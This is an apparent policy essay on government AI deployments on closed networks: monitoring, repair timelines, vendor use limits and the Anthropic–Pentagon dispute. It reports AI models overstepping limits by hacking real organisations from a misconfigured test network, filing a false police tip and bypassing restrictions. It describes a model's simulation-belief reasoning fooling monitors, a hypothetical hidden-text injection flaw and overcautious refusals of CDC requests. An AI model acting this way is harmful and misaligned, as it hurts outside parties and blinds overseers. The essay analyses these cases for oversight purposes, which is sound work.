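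On 6 August, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit this, commissioned a new review from the law firm Covington & Burling. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

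Microsoft hosted the data, but its privacy commitments stopped its investigators from opening it. The investigators relied on the company's own records, including financial statements and emails, which contained evidence of how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services. These records had not led Microsoft to raise the issue itself, though they helped confirm the accusation once it was made. Smith thanked *The Guardian* and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not access.

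The decision also came too late for Microsoft to do much about the surveillance beyond ending its own part in it. According to extracts from *The Guardian*'s later reporting published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved the data out of the country within days of the first article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

The supplier in this case ran a commercial cloud and billed the customer. Even so, its power to cut the customer off depended on a newspaper's reporting, not on the constant surveillance a government buyer may imagine. On an air-gapped network, the supplier may not even have usage figures to examine, and a source who describes classified work to a reporter risks prison.

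### Misbehaviour that nobody requested

Monitoring also has to catch misbehaviour by the model when the user has done nothing wrong. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is useful evidence because the company had almost every advantage. It had built the models, held transcripts of what they did, and had staff who specialised in reading them.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic began to search its own records two days later. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets on a sealed network, but a misconfiguration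 had left the network connected to the internet. The earliest incidents dated from April, and nobody had looked for them in the three months before the search. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

The search also missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic staff came across it in August, in a set of transcripts that the first scan had left out, while they were gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

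A further report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), followed on 9 October. It covers less serious behaviour, such as exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, or getting round a restriction to reach data that required payment. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the police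 as calling the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic tested several monitors on the three break-ins it disclosed in July to see whether better monitoring would have caught them sooner. Its new monitors that watch and block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably, and the hacking classifiers it ships with its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three. A newer set of monitors, which review the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and this reasoning led the monitors to the same conclusion.

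An agency choosing monitors should make sure that at least one judges the model's actions without relying on the model's explanation. Blocking actions as they happen may interrupt urgent work when there is a false alarm, but it is probably still worthwhile for an agent that can change records or send orders.

### Who would notice on an air-gapped network?

Isolating a model on a sealed network prevents the developer from monitoring it, but also protects outsiders from the model. For example, the model cannot send tips to the Philadelphia police. This protection depends on the network being properly sealed. Anthropic and its testing partner both wrongly believed for months that their models had no internet access.

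Inside the network, the model can still reach whatever its operators have connected it to. Anthropic describes most of the October cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not otherwise complete a task. On a classified network, the restriction might be the rule that keeps one project's secrets from another project's staff. An agent that bypassed it would give its user a better answer, and the user might not know where the extra material came from.

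Anthropic found its own cases through a competitor's disclosure, an outside evaluator that needed transcripts, and a search too large for people to do by hand. A closed network has none of these by default. Its operators might read about a competitor's incident in the news, but they would need complete transcripts of what their agents had done, enough computing power to search them, and someone assigned to do the search. Without these, probably nobody would notice similar cases for a long time.

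### Responsibility without sight

Anthropic's description of its position suggests a simple defence, that a developer cannot be responsible for model behaviour it cannot see. This is partly right. If an officer uses a model for unlawful surveillance on a network the developer is not allowed to access, the officer and the officer's superiors are to blame. Expecting the developer to detect that act would be unreasonable and would take pressure off the people who could have prevented it.

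Being unable to see how its model is used does not generally excuse a developer, because the developer agreed to the terms that prevent it from seeing. OpenAI asked the same customer for classifiers and for researchers with security clearances, and says it got them. Perhaps Anthropic could not have got them when it first made its models available for classified work, but a developer can ask, and can decline the contract if nobody would be monitoring the model's use. If being unable to see were a complete excuse, developers could avoid blame by agreeing to contracts with less monitoring.

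A developer can fulfill some of its duties without seeing the customer's network. It can test the model before delivery, supply classifiers and instructions for keeping useful logs, and pass on what it learns elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, now knows that some of its models work around restrictions and that a model's reasoning can mislead the monitor that reads it. An agency running one of those models on a closed network needs that information and is unlikely to discover it alone.

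The January break-in complicates the argument from the other side. Anthropic had the transcript for about seven months before anyone recognised what was in it, so a developer's ability to see is no guarantee that it will look. OpenAI has now said publicly that it can verify compliance with its red lines inside the Pentagon's classified systems. If someone crosses one of them undetected, OpenAI will find it hard to plead that it couldn't have known. (What a court would make of either company's position is a question of liability law.)

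### Substitutes for the developer's own monitoring

Cleared vendor staff are the closest replacement. They know how the model normally behaves and would recognise strange behaviour that a general security officer might miss. But the agency controls their access, and secrecy law restricts what they can tell their employer. OpenAI presents its cleared researchers as a safeguard, whereas Anthropic told the court that any cleared engineers would be there solely to do the Pentagon's bidding. To count as monitors, such staff would need a written right to read alerts and a sample of the logs, and a named official outside the programme to report to. OpenAI has published no such terms. Foreign governments are unlikely to accept vendor staff as monitors on their most secret systems, since the staff would usually be citizens of another country.

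A government can also do its own monitoring, and there is some evidence that it can do so well. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 live internet access and tested it with Anthropic's hacking safeguards switched off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute identified the behaviour and published an account of it on 4 August, more than two months before Anthropic's assessment.

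Kristen Smith (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified AI work, gained over a million users in its first two months. No office can read that much traffic, so automated monitors would have to review most of it. Developers can help equip these monitors. For joint testing, Anthropic told American and British government testers how its safeguards work and what their known weaknesses are, and gave them direct access to classifier scores. It could provide similar material with a delivered model.

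The harder problem is organisational. The unit that runs a model is badly placed to report its own misuse of it, so the monitors should answer to someone else. They also need access to logs from across the agency, because the patterns that exposed the espionage campaign would be missed if each office could examine only its own. But secret work is divided up so that few people have such broad access. One compromise would be to let software compare activity across compartments and show a cleared reviewer only the cases it flags.

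Inspectors general are more independent. They are watchdogs within US government agencies who can demand records and who report to both Congress and the head of the agency. An inspector general could establish whether a classified system keeps logs, whether anyone reads them and what happened after past alerts. That would be a valuable check on the monitors, but audits take months and examine past events, so they cannot replace live monitoring. Inspectors general also have limited independence. The law allows the defence secretary to block the Pentagon's inspector general from some investigations involving operational plans or intelligence, provided Congress receives the reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

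Under any of these arrangements, the developer may not learn about faults that it needs to correct in other customers' models. Declassified incident summaries could provide that information. Anthropic's October report suggests that such summaries would have to reveal little. The company omitted the names of the affected organisations, at their request, and some details that might expose weaknesses in their systems, but described what its models had done clearly enough for another developer to look for the same behaviour.

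A summary from a classified network could likewise omit the mission and the data, but it would need to give the model's version, the kind of task, the action the model took and which safeguard failed or worked. An agency would be tempted to publish only harmless cases, so someone outside the unit involved, perhaps the inspector general, should choose which to publish. Where even a summary is too sensitive to publish, the agency could give it to the developer's cleared staff. At present, the known reports go from developers to the government. In October, Anthropic notified each affected government agency and briefed the White House. The contract clauses that OpenAI has published do not oblige the Pentagon to notify OpenAI of incidents, and incident-reporting laws that apply to developers are of little use for incidents the developer never hears about.

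## Updates and the duty to repair

Noticing a fault is of little use unless someone can repair it. On a closed network, the developer makes most repairs but only the government can install them, so a delay by either leaves the fault in place.

### One flaw, two routes

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a model that reads documents and acts on them. A certain kind of hidden text in a file makes the model obey whoever wrote the file instead of the user. Every copy of that version has the same flaw.

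On its own service, the developer reproduces the attack and looks for a quick way to block it. It might train a classifier to spot the hidden text, or limit what the model may do after opening an unfamiliar file. A more lasting repair usually takes further training, which produces new weights. The developer then reruns its tests to check that the attack fails and nothing else has got worse. It can try the new version on a few customers before moving the rest, and switch back the same day if something goes wrong.

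For a closed network, the developer does the same work, but getting the repair installed takes longer. Someone has to tell the agency about the flaw, copy the repaired files onto a disk, carry the disk inside and check that nobody has altered the files on the way. The agency has to test the new version with its own documents and classifiers. If the agency has fine-tuned its copy, the developer's new weights won't include that fine-tuning, so the agency must repeat it on the new version and test the result. A security official then has to approve the change before technicians can install it.

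### How long approval takes

In the United States, a senior official must formally accept the security risk of a government system before anyone uses it, an approval called an Authorization to Operate (ATO). Carroll's *Outpaced* (2026) found no official figures on how long the whole process or its stages take. A cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects found timelines of up to 36 months. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Authorization to Operate* reports that in April 2025 Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, planned to use AI tools to shorten a process that took months or years. But a division of the General Services Administration, a civilian agency, cut its approval time from more than six months to less than one, according to 18F's *Taking the ATO process from 6 months to 30 days* (2018).

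Most of these figures describe the approval of whole systems. An update to an approved system may not need a new review unless the change is "significant", a word the rules do not define precisely. In Carroll's hypothetical example, a programme manager can install an update and ask for forgiveness later, or wait months while people in the field go without the repair. New weights would probably count as a significant change, since they can alter a model's behaviour on any subject.

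The approving officials have had good reason to be slow, because they could get into trouble for a breach but nobody held them accountable for the harm a delay caused. A former intelligence officer told Carroll that critical fixes were "sitting on the shelf waiting to go through the ATO process", and believed that civilians had died because of faulty software. A slow security check can itself be dangerous, although this example is one unnamed person's account.

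A classified cloud does not necessarily solve the problem. An Amazon employee told Carroll that the approval process can keep Amazon from bringing its more secure designs to its secret and top-secret clouds. OpenAI's cloud-only deployment for the Pentagon may therefore be slower to repair than its commercial service, even though OpenAI runs the safeguards.

In 2018, an Air Force software unit called Kessel Run began using a different approach, in which officials approve the process that produces updates instead of each update. This works well for ordinary software, and it should work for classifiers and the programs around a model. It is less suitable for new weights, because automated tests cover only a small part of what a model can do. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires deadlines for approvals across the Pentagon and written reasons for delays, but it does not bind the officials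 who approve systems for the intelligence agencies.

### An illustrative backlog

The durations in this table are invented, but they show how the steps add up.

| Step | Vendor's cloud | Closed network |
|---|---|---|
| Developer makes the repair | 1 week | 1 week |
| Developer retests the model | 1 week | 1 week |
| Courier delivers the files and staff check them | None | 1 week |
| Agency repeats its fine-tuning and tests | None | 2 weeks |
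| Official approves the change | None | 6 weeks |
| Technicians install it | Minutes | 1 week |
| Total | 2 weeks | 12 weeks |

Suppose also that someone discovers a serious flaw every 8 weeks. The average number of known, unrepaired flaws is the discovery rate multiplied by the time each repair takes, which gives 1/8 × 2 = 0.25 in the cloud and 1/8 × 12 = 1.5 on the closed network. This relation, Little's law, holds even if discoveries are irregular, as long as the long-run averages are stable.

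If the flaws turn up at regular intervals, the cloud model has no known flaw for six weeks out of every eight. The closed copy always has at least one, and half the time it has two, because the next flaw turns up before the agency finishes repairing the previous one.

Halving the approval time would reduce the average backlog from 1.5 to about 1.1. Even if the agency abolished approval, the average would be 0.75, three times the figure for the cloud. If the agency instead accepted deliveries only once a quarter, each repair would wait another six and a half weeks on average, and the backlog would rise to about 2.3.

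A flaw on a closed network is usually harder to exploit, since an attacker first has to get something onto the network. But an intelligence agency collects its adversaries' documents and may feed them to the model, so text hidden in them could easily reach it. The adversary may also already know about the flaw if the developer has announced a repair for everyone else.

### The Pentagon's thirty-day target

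In January 2026, the Department of War (2026) adopted an AI strategy that requires officials to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". The strategy lists security approvals, testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not imposed by statute. The department also tells staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model does not reliably behave as intended.

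The 30-day target could help with repairs, because a developer often fixes old flaws in its next model. But in the illustrative example, the agency needs ten weeks after the developer has finished. To meet the target, it would have to shorten several steps, and testing is tempting to cut because skipping a test causes no visible trouble until something goes wrong. The strategy also sets no deadline for repairing models already in use, so an office could receive every new model on time and leave the old ones running with known flaws.

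The number of suppliers adds to the work. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks. If each company released four models a year, officials would have a new one to examine about every 11 days, in addition to any repairs. It would be more sensible to fast-track narrow repairs, such as a change to a classifier, and give new models the time a full retest takes.

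### What else comes with a repair

An update to the weights rarely changes only one thing. A version trained to ignore hidden text may also refuse more requests or do worse at a task that one office relies on. The recipient can't take the repair without the other changes, because they all come from the same training.

A government that refuses updates keeps the old flaws, while outsiders continue to find new ways to exploit them. If it accepts updates, it also accepts whatever the supplier has since decided about how the model should behave, including decisions made under pressure from the supplier's own government. Few governments would refuse every update, and a federal court in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon remarked that the department cannot use AI "trapped in amber".

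The supplier can also exert influence by withholding updates. This takes longer to cause harm than a sudden cut-off, such as the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, and the supplier can more easily deny that it is deliberate, since repairs can also be delayed for ordinary reasons.

Governments can reduce this dependence by asking for repairs separately from new features, where the developer can separate them, and by comparing each version with the last before installing it. They can also make suppliers easier to replace. The Department of War requires AI systems to have documented connections between their parts, so that another company can replace a part without the main contractor's help. This would let the department drop a supplier that stopped sending repairs, though the replacement model would need its own tests and approval.

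### Four duties and when they end

A contract that promises "support" leaves unclear whether the developer must warn the recipient about flaws, supply fixes, maintain an old version or help the recipient return to an earlier one. These duties differ in cost and in the reasons for ending them.

Warning a recipient about a dangerous flaw takes little effort, so the duty to warn should last as long as the developer exists and knows that someone is running the model, even after a paid contract ends. The case is harder when the developer's own government forbids the warning, perhaps because its intelligence services want to use the flaw against the recipient. A foreign buyer cannot rule this out by contract, which is one reason to have its own testers.

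The duty to supply a fix can reasonably end on an agreed date. It may end earlier if the recipient has changed the model so much that the developer's fix no longer works. In that case, the developer should still warn the recipient about the flaw, because the altered copy may well have it too.

Supporting an old version means repairing the model that the recipient has already tested and approved, instead of telling the recipient to move to the newest one. This is expensive because the developer has to make and test a separate repair for each version, but it is also the best protection against unwanted changes. Developers will eventually want to stop, and the fair way to do so is to give the recipient enough notice to approve a successor. On a network where even a repair takes 12 weeks, a month's notice would be far too short.

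The developer should help the government roll back an update that makes things worse. A government with readable weights can keep the previous copy, but it also needs the classifiers and software that worked with that copy. If the weights are encrypted, it needs a key that still opens the old version. Rollback restores whatever flaw the update repaired, so the developer should also advise on temporary protections. The duty to help with rollback can end once the government has tested and accepted the new version.

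### What the owners of an F-35 depend on

Foreign owners of the F-35, an American stealth fighter, have faced these problems for years. They hold the aircraft and decide when to fly them, but they depend on the United States for spare parts, a logistics network called ALIS (now being replaced by ODIN) and mission data files. These files describe the radars and other threats an aircraft may meet, and help it recognise and avoid them.

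According to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 Partner Support Complex*, an American unit programs and tests the files for foreign owners, who pay the full cost. US policy does not let these countries run independent tests outside the continental United States, and US citizens must do some of the work. Britain and Australia have 60 military staff working alongside 30 Americans in their shared laboratory in the United States. Italy has completed a file on its own, Aronson reports in *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*, but its staff did the work inside the same complex and still cannot do it elsewhere.

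In March 2025, after President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine, European newspapers asked whether the United States could remotely disable exported F-35s. The Pentagon's F-35 programme office replied, "There is no kill switch," according to Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’* (2025). Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that this was possible. The Swiss defence ministry, in a statement carried in Lockheed Martin's *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently*, said that nobody could block the aircraft from outside and that Switzerland needed no consent to use its weapons in its own defence.

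No evidence has emerged to contradict these statements, but they do not address what would happen if support stopped. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst, told Breaking Defense that without updates the aircraft could still fly but enemy air defences would be much more likely to shoot them down. Without American spares and maintenance staff, they would not fly for long. For *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, TWZ asked the programme's office about its procedures for disconnecting a country. The office gave a general assurance that "well-established agreements" ensured support.

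Switzerland's contract entitles it to the same standard of aircraft as other customers, known as Block 4. This protects it from receiving an inferior export version, but the supplier still decides what the standard contains and when it arrives. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the programme every year, has reported that the Pentagon expected Block 4 to include fewer capabilities than planned. A package of upgrades that Block 4 depends on was about three years late, according to *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026).

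Allison's main subject is the 2026 audit, which the Pentagon has withheld from publication. Britain is a close partner and customer, but a British minister told Parliament in September that his ministry had not seen the audit either. The audits cover cost, schedule, production and readiness, and Britain may well learn about dangerous faults through other channels.

Israel negotiated much more independence than other F-35 owners. TWZ reports that Israel can operate outside the logistics network, install its own software and carry out heavy maintenance itself. Even so, after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the United States rushed it updated mission data files within a week and a half, according to *US quickly updated Israeli F-35s after Hamas attack, officials say* (Losey, 2023). The Pentagon official who described the update admitted that the programme was "still not where it needs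 to be" on these files. The speed of an update evidently depended in part on how much the supplier wanted to help.

Support can end, as it did for Turkey in 2019, when the United States expelled it from the F-35 programme, mainly because it had bought Russian air-defence missiles. The United States also blocked delivery of aircraft that Turkey had already paid for.

An owner might try to alter the software. The Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, claimed in February 2026 that this was possible with the F-35 and compared it to "jailbreaking" an iPhone. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) is sceptical, since the aircraft runs on more than eight million lines of code. It also warns that a country that made unauthorised changes might lose later upgrades and mission data.

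A government with readable weights is better placed than the Dutch because it can fine-tune its model cheaply and needs no sealed parts from the supplier. But it could lose access to later versions if its changes broke the contract. The model would keep working, as the aircraft would for a while, but it would become easier to attack as its known flaws accumulated.

### What the designer of a civil aircraft owes

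In civil aviation, the supplier's duty to repair is a legal one. A company that designs an airliner needs the regulator's approval of the design, called a type certificate, which carries continuing duties. Under the rules published by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, the certificate holder must collect and analyse reports of faults from operators and others. It must report any possible unsafe condition within 72 hours of identifying it. If the design is to blame, the holder must investigate and say what it intends to do. Guidance calls for first findings within 30 days and, in principle, a full analysis within three months. When the regulator orders a correction, the holder must propose one and, once the regulator has approved it, send instructions to every known operator.

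A similar rule for AI models would need both the duty to analyse and the deadline. A duty to review its records regularly might have led Anthropic to discover its January break-in, which nobody recognised for about seven months. A deadline alone would not have, because the 72 hours start when the company recognises that something may be unsafe.

A designer can still give up responsibility for an aircraft by surrendering its certificate. If it does so, or ceases to exist, the aircraft becomes what EASA calls an "orphan", and under current rules newly orphaned aircraft may not fly. In July 2025, after BAE Systems surrendered its certificate for the HS 748, an old turboprop, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority permanently revoked the certificate. The revocation invalidated the airworthiness certificates of all the affected aircraft.

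BAE also surrendered its certificate for a later turboprop, the ATP. According to Cargo Facts Connect's *EnComm Aviation’s Jackton Obuola discusses BAE lawsuit*, this halted the freight business of EnComm, a Kenyan airline, in September 2025 and led it to write off more than $100 million. EnComm had the world's last ATP fleet and used it to carry humanitarian aid. It is now seeking $160 million from BAE in the High Court in London, Osborne reports in *Kenyan Cargo Carrier Sues BAE After ATP Type Certificate Withdrawal*. ch-aviation's *Kenya’s EnComm sues BAE Systems over ATP support withdrawal* mentions earlier claims that BAE had promised support for as long as one ATP remained in service. Whatever the court decides, a buyer should get a promise like that in writing, along with the compensation due if the supplier breaks it.

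The orphan rule protects passengers from aircraft that nobody maintains. Applied to AI, it would stop agencies from running models that nobody repairs, but it would also let any supplier shut down a government's model by giving up responsibility for it. Few defence ministries would accept that. A better version would let another qualified organisation take over the duties. The developer would then have to give that organisation enough of its training data, tools and tests to make repairs, which most developers would resist.

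Armed forces have their own aviation rules because EU civil aviation rules do not cover aircraft on military, police, customs and similar state duties. In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority's *Fault Reporting and Investigation* says that the official responsible for each type of aircraft should make sure the designer investigates faults and gives timely advice on correcting them. The official should also notify those in charge of flying when a fault increases the risk to life.

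An agency that runs a model on a closed network could appoint someone to do the same. This person would keep a list of known flaws and how long each has gone unrepaired, press the developer for fixes and the security office to approve them, and have the authority to restrict the model or take it out of service when a repair takes too long.

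## Use limits and the fear of a vendor veto

An official who takes a government's faulty model out of service works for that government. In early 2026 the Pentagon accused Anthropic, the vendor of Claude, of wanting a similar power over a model that worked. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting the model choose and kill targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted both limits removed.

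### From a contract term to a blacklist

Most of the undisputed facts come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the two limits applied from the start. For two years, nobody in the Pentagon treated the limits as a security risk. A Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its commercial ones, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

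The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two. On 9 January, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, extended the demand to every supplier. In the AI strategy that set the 30-day target for new models, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

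Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This second argument gets stronger as models improve, though the one about reliability may no longer apply.

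Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy was there, and the government has not disputed her account. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but added that the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

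Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Hegseth also barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

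The two sides kept negotiating anyway. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had just written the Pentagon's risk assessment, emailed Amodei a draft contract and said he thought they were "very close". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports cited by Lin said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

### Could Anthropic build its limits into Claude?

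Michael's assessment, a four-page memo, was the government's entire written rationale at the time. Its premise is that a supplier with strong views about how the military should use its product may build those views into it. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly change the model's behaviour in advance to suit its own moral judgements, whatever the contract allowed.

The government's main example was that in 2025 Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic replied that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that the company had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that anyone at the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution.

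Anthropic said the two disputed limits existed only in its contract terms. Claude Gov, the version for national-security agencies, includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. The government eventually conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Michael was right that a developer can build limits into its model. Every developer does so by training it to refuse some requests, and the CDC case shows that a refusal meant for the public can unintentionally obstruct an agency. But the government needed a reason to think that Anthropic would add limits covertly. A company planning sabotage would have done better to accept the Pentagon's clause and say nothing. Anthropic instead argued openly over two sentences in a contract and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to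 another supplier.

### Would the military notice?

Michael also argued that the military might not detect such a change. He called the model a black box that could contain hidden biases or back doors, and warned that it might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. He was wrong about drift, because a deployed Claude model does not change. To alter its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

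Before that decision, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the replacement with prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. The government had also begun an audit of the Anthropic software already in use, and did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

The government could have developed this argument further, since testing cannot rule out behaviour that appears only in situations the testers did not imagine. A military that relies on AI has good reason to worry about that. But the worry applies equally to every supplier, and the natural response is to test all of their models more thoroughly and avoid depending on a single supplier.

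### Certainty during an operation

Michael's most alarming claim was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He relied on two episodes. In one, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the questions raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

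The other episode was a meeting in December 2025. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Any commander would object, because nobody has time during an attack to find the right executive and explain a classified situation by phone.

Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote kill switch, and the government produced no evidence of either. Before the designations, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Anthropic had offered the telephone call as a way to relax the limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any say over operations apart from the limits.

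The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might well shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The government's lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern.

No supplier could give the military the certainty it wanted, whatever terms the supplier accepted, because any current model might behave in ways the government doesn't want. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard oral argument in Anthropic's other case in May. Anthropic uses the same argument for keeping Claude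 out of lethal autonomous warfare, since a model should not choose whom to kill if it is too unpredictable for the military to trust its supplier.

### Who should decide?

The Pentagon has a better argument that does not depend on sabotage. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, argues that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court.

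This is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had never challenged the Pentagon's right to choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. A contract limit becomes something like a veto only when the customer can't easily leave. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude, and during that time it would have had to choose between following the limits, breaking them and doing without the model. A buyer can reduce this risk by keeping a second model ready.

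The word "lawful" also settles less than Thayer assumes. In a secret programme, the executive's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what the law permits, and a court may never review their answer. Amodei argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up. Congress could resolve the matter by writing either limit into a statute, which would bind every supplier's model and would be passed by legislators whom voters can remove.

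### Compelling a developer to supply

The 1950 Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put government orders for national defence ahead of other work. Hegseth threatened to use it but never did. Lin thought the threat undermined Hegseth's case, because it treated Anthropic as essential to national security only days before Hegseth called the company a danger.

Those two views are easier to reconcile than she allowed, since a government may distrust a supplier precisely because it needs the product and can't replace it. The remedies are much harder to reconcile. If the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would secretly corrupt its next model, forcing the company to build that model against its will would have made the danger worse.

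Compulsion would work best against a limit that exists only in a contract. The military already had Claude running, and lifting the contractual limits would have required no work from Anthropic's engineers. Removing a refusal from the weights would be harder to compel because it takes skilled people who want to do it well. Some might resign, and officials would struggle to tell whether the others weren't trying hard or the problem was difficult. Compulsion would also do little to secure good repairs, since a company could obey an order for a new version by delivering a poor one.

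Foreign governments generally have no comparable power over American developers. Washington's power may even harm them, because a developer that must serve Washington first could fall behind on its contracts with other governments.

### Two rulings on two laws

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Lin suspended the government's measures in her case in March and ruled for the company in August. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation, citing the military conflict then under way. It upheld that designation 2–1 on 25 September. Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

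| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is bad intent needed? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Harmless, since Anthropic later put its case and lost |
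| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Lin found unlawful retaliation partly because of the order of events. The Pentagon first raised the idea of a supply-chain risk after the quarrel became public, and in his memo Michael cited Anthropic's statements to the press as a reason the risk had grown. He finished the memo one business day after Hegseth had announced its conclusion. Michael was also the official negotiating with Anthropic, although the Pentagon's rules assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence.

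Lin also held that Section 3252 did not apply to Anthropic, because Congress wrote it for covert sabotage by hostile actors and Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with the company. Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and left it free to end its contracts lawfully.

The law before the D.C. Circuit has a broader definition. It covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its operation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the dictionary definitions the majority relied on. To manipulate is to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires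 a bad motive, so Katsas could accept that Anthropic had "noble intentions" and still rule against it.

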